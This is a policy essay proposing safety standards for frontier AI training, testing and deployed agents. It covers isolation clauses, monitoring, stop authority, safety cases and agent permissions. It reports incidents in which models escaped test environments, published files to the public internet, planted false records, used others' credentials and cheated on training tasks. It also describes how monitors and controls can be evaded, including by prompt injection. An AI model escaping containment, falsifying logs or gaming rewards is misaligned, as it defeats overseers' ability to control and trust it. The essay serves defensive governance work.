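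According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that replacing state AI laws with federal ones would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption. He also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

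The savings estimate is not independent and depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Rules that made customers trust agents more could speed up adoption instead of slowing it. The number of bills is also a poor measure of conflict, because most of them failed and those that passed deal with many subjects. Tam discusses four states' laws on frontier AI safety. Where the laws' requirements are compatible, a developer can comply with all of them by following the strictest.

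The content of the national rule also matters. If Congress overrode state laws without imposing similar duties, firms would have a single set of rules that required very little of them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Lieu accepts that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress has set a reasonable standard, but he opposes making the federal standard a ceiling. The FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill on the subject, would have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on matters such as audits and incident reports. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a revision that would preserve state laws that are more protective.

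A federal minimum of that kind would protect people in states that have no AI law, but it would not give CCIA the single rulebook it wants, because states could still add their own requirements. Congress could reduce the burden on developers without weakening protections by standardising the procedures. A developer that has lost control of an agent could then send one report, with one set of definitions, to every authority entitled to it, instead of working out which states allow 72 hours to report and which allow 15 days.

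## What a standard could require during training, testing and internal use

A safe practice standard could place duties on a developer from the start of training and cover every later use of the model, including use by the developer's own staff. Public release is easy to identify, and it is when customers first face the risk, but duties that began then would have come too late for the Hugging Face breach.

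### Harm before release

According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic revealed in August 2026 that it had developed "Model 2", a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic has no plans to release it, so duties that begin at release would never apply to it, however the company's staff used it.

A developer may also use models internally without the safeguards it applies to customers' use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. The 133 million chats affected are far more than a small laboratory experiment would involve, though they are not evidence that any contractor wanted such help.

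In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour, some involving unreleased models. During a test of how well a model cited public data, the model could not find what it needed, so it uploaded a file to a hosting service and tried to cite that. In another case, agents that were supposed to work only with local files had trouble sharing them, and one agent put the files on the public internet and sent the others a link (The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*). OpenAI warned that the cases do not show how often such behaviour occurs (The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*).

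Existing rules cover this stage only partly. California's SB 53 covers internal use but leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with Californian and EU law, applies to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones. The April 2025 version of the company's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, had a similar gap. It required safeguards at deployment for models with "High" capability, and extended them to development only when a capability was "Critical".

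Duties that applied to every experiment would burden much harmless research. A standard could apply more narrowly, as OpenAI's own monitoring rule does. Since August 2026, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)). A model that can only produce text for a researcher to read would not need the same precautions as one that can run code.

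### What experts supported in 2023

Experts agreed on the general practices before capable agents existed. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) sent a survey to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. The 51 who replied rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. About 98% agreed at least somewhat that the companies should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits, restrict how people use models and attack their own models to find faults.

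People who favour these practices may have been more likely to reply, and agreeing that a company should test its models commits them to nothing. The survey therefore measures support for the practices, not whether they work. It also doesn't show how much testing is enough. The companies' statements since the 2026 incidents are more useful on that point, because they describe particular safeguards and sometimes give time limits and costs.

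### Isolated tests

Isolating the test environment keeps a failed test from affecting anyone outside it. At a minimum, the environment should have no route to the internet or to the developer's other systems. Someone should confirm this before each run, because an engineer may have changed a setting that makes the environment insecure.

In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, an outside tester's environment had an open internet connection. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since added a classifier, a program that recognises unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation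 and began having unreleased models look for ways out.

The main difficulty is that an agent meant for the internet eventually has to learn to use it. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. A developer can give agents stored copies of web pages instead, but agents can then attack the service that supplies the copies. The package service that OpenAI's agents exploited in July was a substitute of this kind.

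### Duties on outside testers

Without duties on contractors, a developer could avoid a rule on isolation by sending its tests elsewhere. The minimum is a contract that holds the tester to the developer's own rules and requires prompt reports of anything unexpected. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to four practices:

- Run tests in a sealed environment and verify the seal before every evaluation.
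- Before the evaluation, have the model look for weaknesses in the environment and try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each exercise has a solution.
- State in every prompt which targets and actions are in scope.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as it works, and end the exercise if it leaves the permitted scope.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Anthropic advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". Its models had been falsely told that they had no access, and when they found evidence that the internet was real, they may have interpreted it as part of the simulation. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a sponsor of the proposed ban on superintelligence, quotes Anthropic's account of one case in which Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack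 if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

Contractors are difficult to supervise. According to the letter, the earliest incident was in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. More control over testers would help a developer notice such problems, but would also give it more influence over people who are supposed to judge its product independently. A standard could reduce this conflict by letting the developer set containment conditions but not restrict what the tester may conclude.

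### Tests before internal use

Employees give a model real work and sometimes access to valuable systems. Before anyone outside the research team gets access to the model, the developer should at minimum have results from one set of tests for what it can do and another for what it tends to do. The developer should repeat the tests when it trains the model further or gives it new tools.

Such tests will miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods, during which employees saw failures that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had learned, and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. A sensible standard would therefore let internal use grow in stages, starting with few people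 and little access.

Anthropic also said, in its follow-up to the July incidents, that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misconduct this severe. It added a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up that a model cannot solve without going out of scope. Anthropic advises testers to confirm that every exercise has a solution, which makes sense when they are measuring hacking skill, but they need an impossible task to test whether a model gives up honestly. A standard should allow impossible tasks for that purpose and require the strictest isolation when testers use them.

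### Monitoring training and internal agents

Training can teach a model to misbehave. In reinforcement learning, a model that finds a way to cheat on a task earns the same reward as one that solves it, so it may learn to cheat. Anthropic tested how far this can go by training a model on 80 real training environments where models had cheated or could cheat. It then put the model into simulations where another language model played the outside world. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated systems belonging to other companies. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

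The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the training caused the change. However, the model was trained on an unusually high proportion of faulty tasks, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its normal quality control works. The experiment supports requiring developers to check training tasks, but it doesn't show how many faulty tasks they can safely tolerate.

At a minimum, a standard would require developers to inspect tasks before a model trains on them, monitor the model as it trains, and save versions they can return to. In February 2026, Anthropic returned to an earlier version of Mythos Preview, discarding three days of training, after seeing signs of cheating. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including opportunities to cheat and broken tasks.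 Human reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

False alarms are also a problem when monitoring agents. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agent tasks a day, of which 10 involve dangerous behaviour. If its monitor catches nearly all of those but also flags 0.5% of the harmless tasks, it will raise about 510 alarms a day, about 500 of them false. If each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, the developer needs about 32 people working eight-hour shifts. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the number of alarms, but the monitor would then miss more of the dangerous tasks.

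OpenAI tries to solve this by monitoring in several stages. Detectors continuously inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough AI investigators, so people see only the cases that remain. In August the company estimated that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. This is a substantial expense for a firm whose rivals do not do similar monitoring.

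There is some evidence that the system works. In September a model in training reached the internet through a configuration fault. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later. By contrast, the breach of June and July had gone on for weeks. But the figures come from OpenAI, and they exclude any escapes that its monitors may have missed.

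### Security for model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer cannot get the copy back. A standard could require, at a minimum, that few people and programs have access to the weights, that no one can export them alone, and that the computers holding them block unapproved outgoing traffic. Anthropic says it has reduced the number of accounts with standing access and now blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. OpenAI's framework includes encryption and multi-person approval of sensitive actions, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

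A limit on outgoing traffic helps protect large models from theft partly because their files are so big. A model with 405 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.1 405B, takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Copying it would take a thief more than 22 hours at 10 megabytes a second, or over nine days at one megabyte a second, which gives the developer time to notice.

Researchers and a growing number of AI agents working for them need to use the weights every day, and every restriction on access slows some of this work. An agent with legitimate access may also be better placed to misuse the weights than an outsider. Developers cannot publish their defences in detail without helping attackers, so a standard would have to let inspectors see more than the public does.

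### Who can stop a run

Monitoring is of little use if nobody acts on an alarm, as happened with OpenAI's alert of June 2026. A standard could require the developer to name someone on every shift who may stop a run without asking permission and will not be penalized if the stop turns out to be unnecessary.

People under pressure to finish a run tend to delay stopping it, because the disruption from an unnecessary stop is easier to see than an accident that was prevented. A time limit helps by making stopping the default. Under the procedure that OpenAI described in August, the most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

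Shutdown mechanisms also have to work in practice. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can now stop research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. An inspector could verify this with a surprise drill, and has reason to. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* describes an essay by David Robinson, who had worked on safety transparency at the company. He cited several incidents, including one in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

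Written conditions for stopping, unlike named people, commit the developer before it knows how expensive the stop will be. Leading developers have had such conditions for years. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared provided for halting development if safeguards were not sufficient. But someone has to decide what is sufficient, often when a launch is near. A specific condition, such as "Stop if an agent makes any connection outside the approved list", leaves much less room for wishful thinking.

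Conditions for restarting need similar care. When OpenAI restarted its cyber tests after the July crash, agents got around its repairs within a day. A better condition would have required a new attempt to get around the repairs before the restart, and approval from someone not responsible for finishing the test. The main difficulty is writing conditions for failures nobody has seen before. A developer can partly solve this with a general condition that any unexplained behaviour stops the run until the developer can explain it, but that again relies on judgement.

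### A clause on isolation

"Test dangerous capabilities only in isolation" is good advice, but it makes a poor rule because it does not define which tests count, what isolation means or how anyone would check compliance. The version below shows how a standard could make it checkable. It draws mostly on the practices Anthropic asks of outside testers, and its numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Possible wording |
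|---|---|
| Scope | This clause applies to any test in which a model can run code or use tools, if the test measures its ability to cause serious harm or if the developer has reduced its normal safeguards. It binds the developer and any contractor. |
| Required action | Before each run, the operator closes every connection except the one to the model itself. A service shared with other runs or systems counts as a connection. An automatic check then tries to reach a fixed list of outside and internal addresses from within the environment. |
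| Record | The operator stores the time, model version, configuration, result of every attempted connection and name of the person who approved the run. Neither the operator nor the model can alter this record. |
| Pass criterion | Every attempted connection fails. Since the last change to the model or environment, the model under test has also made 300 supervised attempts to escape, inside a second sealed environment, and none has succeeded. |
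| Exception | If a test needs an outside connection, a named person outside the test team approves it in writing, lists the permitted addresses and sets an end time. Someone watches the run as it happens and can cut the connection. |

The clause would have applied to the incidents of 2026. The automatic check would have found the open connection in Anthropic's case before the run began. The clause would also have prohibited OpenAI's test, because it counts shared services as connections. A ban on direct internet access alone would have allowed that test, since the environment had no direct access. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so the exception procedure would have applied and someone would have had to watch the run.

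The clause would not guarantee isolation. By the 3/n rule, 300 failed attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to 1%, and a test may involve thousands of runs. A model trying to escape should succeed more often than one merely doing a task, so the rate in those runs may be much lower. But a model that recognised the exercise might hold back. The developer would therefore still need monitoring and a way to stop the run.

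Most of this clause is prescriptive. A purely performance-based version might read: "The operator shall ensure that no model under test can affect any system outside the listed scope." This version would not go out of date when a stronger model appeared, but an inspector could confirm a breach more easily than compliance, because a tester whose environment had never leaked might just have been lucky.

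An inspector can check the prescriptive version in an afternoon by comparing the record with the configuration. But a developer can follow every instruction and still have an environment from which a new model escapes. To reduce that risk, the pass criterion requires the environment to withstand escape attempts by each new model. A standard could prescribe the basic steps, as this one does, and let a developer replace any of them with a method that withstands the same attempts.

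### Safety cases

A developer could meet each of these requirements and still overlook a danger that none of them covers. Bengio and colleagues want developers to present a safety case, a structured argument that is meant to bring the evidence together. AISI's definition, which Anthropic adopted in 2024, limits the argument to "a given application in a given environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to industries where a failure can kill people.

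A simple case might begin with the claim that no agent in a training run can reach the internet. The argument is that an agent would have to get through two separate barriers. The evidence is connection checks, configuration records and the results of escape attempts. Someone who did not write the case then challenges it, for instance by asking whether one stolen password would open both barriers. If it would, the argument fails, even if all the evidence is accurate.

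*Safety Cases* (2024) distinguishes four arguments that a developer might use:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without supervision.
- Control: the system might be able to cause one, but the safeguards around it would prevent that.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause one but will behave as its developers intend.
- Deference: AI advisers that the developer has reason to trust judge the system to be safe.

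As models improve, it becomes harder to argue that they are safe because they are unable to cause harm. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully trust its models to behave well, so it now relies mainly on control for models in training. Developers have to loosen containment when they release a model to customers, and the argument that it is safe then depends more on its trustworthiness. A safety case that justified training a model may therefore be inadequate for releasing it.

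An explicit argument also makes it easier to see which claims depend on others. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research would assess four claims about its models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists them: training did not reward subversion, demanding tests do not provoke it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If monitors could not detect that reasoning, a clean record of internal use proves little, because the record would look clean whether or not the models had attempted subversion.

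### OpenAI's proposal for training

According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison from 2025, Anthropic's policy already provided for such an argument, an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals. OpenAI went further on 28 September 2026, when it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

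The guidelines cover the model's training, containment and monitoring. Developers would look for training tasks that reward cheating, record how often models recognise tests, and keep the programs that grade a model from reading its chain of thought, so that it does not learn to hide its reasoning. They would use versions of the model to attack the test environment and every service it can reach. They would also store transcripts so that nobody can alter them (The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

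卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes in more detail who would make the decisions. Another employee looks for weaknesses in the safety case, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If no one answers a priority alert by its deadline, the run pauses automatically. The developer must also have a plan to pause every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case.

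These requirements would be demanding, but they leave the most important decisions to the developer. The developer sets the thresholds at which a model's awareness of tests blocks a run, sets the deadline for answering an alert, and judges how much risk remains and whether it is acceptable. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment, though OpenAI said in November that it also requires a safety review before either. OpenAI described its practices as a work in progress, and no law requires it to keep them.

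Everyone with a veto works for the company, and they may not be independent of one another. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's safety teams would answer to a vice-president responsible for both research and safety. This may involve safety staff earlier in decisions, as the company intended, but the head of safety could also have to veto a superior's project.

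Written dissent depends on employees feeling free to disagree. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the decision was related to safety concerns. The researchers said the dismissals could discourage others from speaking up (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Whichever account is right, a standard that relies on employees to raise objections should protect those who do.

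The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but would extend veto power to the board and technical staff. He would also count attempted misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. This is sensible because a barrier that stops 50 escape attempts shows the developer that the barrier works, but also that its model keeps trying to escape. A developer that reported only successful escapes would report nothing until the barrier failed.

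A common standard could settle some of the questions OpenAI left open. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to the same post. OpenAI has since proposed that all leading developers show that their safeguards work before their models pass agreed capability levels, starting with how well people can monitor the models. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

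### When a safety case becomes paperwork

Other industries have learned that a safety case can look thorough and still miss serious dangers. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the case was full of errors and had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. Many of the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as a formality.

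AI developers could make the same mistake. A team that expects to continue training has a motive to collect evidence that supports continuing and to stop looking once it has enough. Long documents can make this worse. Anthropic expected in 2024 that a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages, and its risk report of August 2026 was 186 pages long. The Next Web argued that most coverage of the report led with other findings and passed over what it considered the most serious disclosure, the contractors' chats. A reviewer with a deadline might also pass over the most serious finding in a long report.

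The Nimrod review is strong evidence that safety cases can fail, but it concerns one badly written case. The review recommended making safety cases shorter and more practical rather than abolishing them. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil installations since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. The industry also changed its equipment and management in the same period, so it is hard to tell from its later safety record how much the safety cases contributed.

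The risk that AI safety cases become mere paperwork is a reason to tie each important claim to a result that can stop the run. For example, "No model has escaped in 300 attempts, and we will pause if one does" can be proved false and commits the developer to a response, unlike "Our containment is robust." A regulator could also ask how often a safety case, or the dissent attached to it, had delayed or changed a run. If none had done so after several years, the regulator would have good reason to suspect that the developer was writing its cases after deciding to go ahead.

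## What a standard could require of agents in use

A developer can test an agent in a sealed environment, but a customer's agent needs access to the outside world to be useful. The phone-contract agent cannot switch a contract without access to the user's account and money. A standard for agents in use therefore has to control access that a standard for testing could forbid.

An early list of ways to do this comes from Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that OpenAI published in 2023. It has seven practices:

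- Check that the agent is suitable for the task.
- Limit its actions and require approval for the important ones.
- Give it cautious default behaviour.
- Make its activity legible, so that people can follow what it does.
- Monitor it automatically.
- Make its actions traceable to a responsible person or organisation.
- Make sure that someone can always stop it.

Shavit and colleagues wanted developers, deployers and users to agree on what each should do, so that after an accident people could see who had fallen short. They attached more than 30 open questions to their list of practices and said that these practices would not be enough on their own. For example, they left out protection against attackers who hijack an agent.

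The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) covers similar ground in much more detail and includes examples from companies that use agents. It comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean government agency.

### Whether the job suits an agent

An agent that rarely makes a mistake at any one step can still be unreliable over a whole task. If a task takes 50 steps, and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time independently of the others, it completes only about 61% of such tasks without an error (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Shavit and colleagues therefore suggest that deployers test the separate parts of a job and then the complete job, in conditions as close as possible to real use.

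An agent that performs well in one setting can perform badly in another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes below cost. With improved models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as "CEO", the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. But at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This was not a controlled comparison, but a deployer that had tested the system only on Anthropic's staff would have been too optimistic about how it would perform elsewhere.

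IMDA asks firms to consider how much damage an error could do and how likely one is. An error does more damage if the agent can change data as well as read it, or if nobody can undo its actions. Errors are more likely if the agent chooses its own steps or reads material from outside the firm. IMDA also says ordinary software that follows fixed steps is the better choice for some jobs.

Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, applied this approach to its own IT requests. It scored each type of request on how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

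An inspector could check whether the software enforces these tiers, but might disagree with the scores. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, yet if an intruder tricks the agent into resetting an employee's password, a second reset will not undo what the intruder has already read. The scores should therefore account for deliberate attacks as well as mistakes. The published account also gives no error rates, so it shows that a firm can operate such tiers but not how much harm they prevent.

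### Permissions before approvals

A limit on what an agent can access works even when nobody is monitoring the agent. IMDA recommends giving each agent only the tools and data it needs, for a limited time, and never more access than the person it acts for has. It also prefers limits in the surrounding software to written instructions, because a model might fail to follow the instruction "Do not use the payment tool" but cannot use a payment tool it isn't connected to.

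Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses this method for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those terms. It also keeps salaries and bank details from the agent, which receives only reference numbers, so an attacker who tricked the agent could not make it reveal that data. The hardware can enforce only what the director specified, so a false expense claim within the limits might still go through.

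Agents can also combine permitted actions to achieve a forbidden result. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to send email and uses it to persuade a person to do something the agent isn't allowed to do. Connections between products create similar risks. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's examples, therefore confines the agents built into its suppliers' software to each supplier's own system by default. This is less convenient, because an agent in the calendar software can't update the sales database. Finding dangerous combinations in advance remains an open problem, especially if the agent is better at finding them than the people who set its permissions.

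### Two thousand actions a day

Suppose a firm's agent takes 2,000 actions a day, such as reading invoices, updating records, sending emails and making payments. If an employee spent 30 seconds approving each action, the approvals would take nearly 17 hours a day, or more than two full-time jobs. If the firm required approval only for actions that are irreversible or above a spending limit, and these made up 2% of the total, the employee could handle the 40 daily requests in 20 minutes.

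The other 1,960 actions would go ahead without a person's approval. If 0.5% of them were wrong, that would be about ten mistakes a day, so the firm would need other protections.

A standard could require that ordinary software, rather than the agent, decide which actions need approval. The software can sort actions by the tool involved and the amount of money. An agent that classified its own actions might label a permanent deletion as routine.

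A standard could also require a limit on the total an agent can spend without approval. If only payments above £200 needed approval, the agent could make 50 payments of £190 and spend £9,500 without asking anyone. A daily cap of £1,000 on unapproved payments would block the sixth payment.

The firm also has to be able to find mistakes and reverse them. Suppose an employee spends 50 minutes a day checking 100 of that day's 1,960 unapproved actions, chosen at random. If ten of the 1,960 are mistakes and the employee recognises any they see, they have about a 41% chance of finding at least one on a given day and a 93% chance over five days. The firm should therefore be able to undo the agent's actions for well over a week. If it kept backups for only 24 hours, it would find many mistakes too late to reverse them.

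Approvals can become a formality. If 99% of the agent's requests are sound, the employee will see a bad one only about every two and a half days, and could approve everything unread for a while without anyone noticing. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change a request and how long they take. A low rejection rate may mean that the reviewer has stopped paying attention or that the agent is good. Approving 40 requests in three minutes is a clearer sign of trouble. The firm could measure attention more directly by planting requests it knows are wrong. If reviewers approve five out of 20, roughly a quarter of real bad requests may also be getting through.

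Reviewers also need to understand what they are approving. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complicated commands in plain language, for instance that a command will copy a database without changing it. This helps if the explanation is correct, but an agent that has misunderstood a command may also explain it wrongly. A standard could require the approval screen to show facts that ordinary software, rather than the agent, takes from the pending action, such as the recipient, the amount and whether the action is reversible.

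Approvals that last too long are another risk. A CodeBuddy user can approve a type of command once for a whole project, which saves time but might let a dangerous command through later. Tencent's solution is to ask the user again if a later command looks riskier, for example if it fetches the same web page as before but also writes an unexpected file.

A standard should also cover what happens when an agent asks for approval and nobody answers. IMDA recommends refusing the action by default. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission, so the agent should not decide whether it has approval. The software that carries out the action should first confirm that a person agreed.

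### Defaults when instructions run out

Users seldom say everything they want. Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents should start from common-sense assumptions, such as that users prefer not to spend money, and choose the least disruptive way to reach the goal. If an agent is unsure what the user wants and the answer would change its plan, it should ask. Under this approach, the phone-contract agent would keep the user's number and not accept a longer lock-in without permission.

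Defaults can conflict. If a traveller's flight is cancelled at midnight, an agent that avoids spending money will leave them without a hotel room, while an agent that tries to complete the trip will book an expensive room. Asking the user can settle such conflicts, but the answers may reveal private information. It is also unclear who should be responsible for a bad default, because the developer may never have intended its model for this product and the deployer may not know how the model was trained.

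A standard can be more precise about settings than about behaviour. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, had few security controls at launch, and IMDA advises firms to tighten its permissive settings before they use it. An inspector could install a product with its default settings and list what the agent can read, send, delete and buy. A rule that agents may not spend money or delete files by default would be much easier to check than a rule that agents should be careful.

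### Records and monitors

Shavit and colleagues recommend giving users a list of the agent's actions and, where possible, its reasoning. The list of actions is more dependable, because a model's chain of thought does not always reflect how it reached a decision. To make the list hard to falsify, the software that carries out each action should write the entry, and the agent should not be able to edit it. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents did plant false records.

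A useful activity log entry would give the time, the agent, the action, what changed and who approved it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) considers activity logs, agent identifiers and real-time monitoring. The three work well together. For example, a log without an identifier may show what happened but not whose agent did it.

Detailed logs create privacy risks, particularly when an agent has access to an inbox. A deployer could reduce the risk by recording that the agent opened a message but not storing its text. But investigators may need the text if the message contained a malicious instruction. A standard would have to specify how long the deployer may keep the text and who may read it.

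No one will read 2,000 entries a day, so deployers can have a second AI system review them. Shavit and colleagues estimate that having the same model check everything the agent writes may double the cost of running the system, and the cost rises further if the monitor also reasons at length. A smaller model is cheaper but may miss more. Deployers that compete on price have an incentive to spend less on monitoring, which is a good reason for a standard to set a common minimum.

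A monitor may also fail together with the agent it watches. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. If the monitor reads the same page, both may follow the instructions. Simple alarms provide some protection, because a program that counts failed attempts to open a forbidden file does not follow instructions on a web page. IMDA recommends alerts for attempts at unauthorised access and repeated failures to use a tool. But such alarms catch only the problems that someone thought to count. Nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a monitor can catch mistakes by a more capable agent.

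### Knowing whose agent it is

Shavit and colleagues propose giving each agent a unique identifier, like a company's registration number, that could be used to trace the person or organisation responsible for it. They would leave identification optional in many settings to limit surveillance, but a bank could refuse to deal with an agent that did not identify itself.

In IMDA's more specific version, the identifier should be cryptographically verifiable, so other systems can check mathematically that it is genuine. It should be linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and the firm's records should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. A central register would let the firm cancel the identities of agents it no longer needs.

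Existing identity systems were not designed for agents that serve several people or create their own helpers. For example, one assistant may work for both a manager who is allowed to see salaries and a colleague who is not. It needs different permissions for each, and must not tell the colleague what it learned while working for the manager. If it creates a helper, the helper also needs an identity, and should have no more access than the assistant had for that task. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists research directions for shared systems that agents could rely on, with their limitations and open questions, and describes the list as incomplete.

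Identifiers do little to stop criminals, who can forge or steal them, or agents that break in without identifying themselves. For example, Hugging Face had no opportunity to ask OpenAI's agents for identification before the agents used other people's login details. A standard on identifiers would therefore help most in ordinary transactions, where both sides want the deal to go through and one needs to know whom to contact if it goes wrong.

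### Stopping an agent partway

A user should always be able to stop an agent, completely or in part, for instance by withdrawing its access to a bank card. But stopping it halfway through a task can cause problems. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that has sent two of five meeting invitations when its user turns it off. They suggest that the agent set up a message in advance that would automatically warn the two guests. The phone-contract agent could avoid a worse problem by keeping the old contract until the new one works.

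The stop must also reach any helpers the agent has created, and the agent must not be able to block it. An inspector could test this by stopping an agent at random points during practice tasks and checking what it left behind. The AI Kill Switch Act instead concerns the developer's ability to shut down a whole system.

If the user cannot stop the agent or does not want to, Shavit and colleagues would have the deployer or the data centre step in. These firms would then have to know roughly what their customers' agents were doing, which again raises privacy concerns. They might also abuse this power by shutting down harmless agents, so a standard would have to specify when they may use it.

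A standard could also require a plan for running the service without the agent. Suppose a lender's agent normally fails on 1% of 10,000 loan applications a day, and the lender employs enough people to handle those 100. If a fault stops the agent completely, the same people have to handle all 10,000. A lender in that position will be reluctant to stop the agent even when it should.

### What official texts require

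Singapore's framework for agentic AI covers most of this. The country's digital ministry announced it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026 (MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)). According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative in the United States also aims at voluntary guidelines. Binding rules exist, but they were mostly written for other technology.

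| Text | What it asks for | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Limited access, agent identities, human approval at important points, testing and monitoring | No, but other laws still apply |
| NIST's initiative | Guidelines to inform industry-led standards for agents | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Logs, competent human oversight, and suspension if a risk appears | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest |
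| UK financial rules on outsourcing | Contracts that give the firm and its regulator information and access | Yes, for regulated financial firms |

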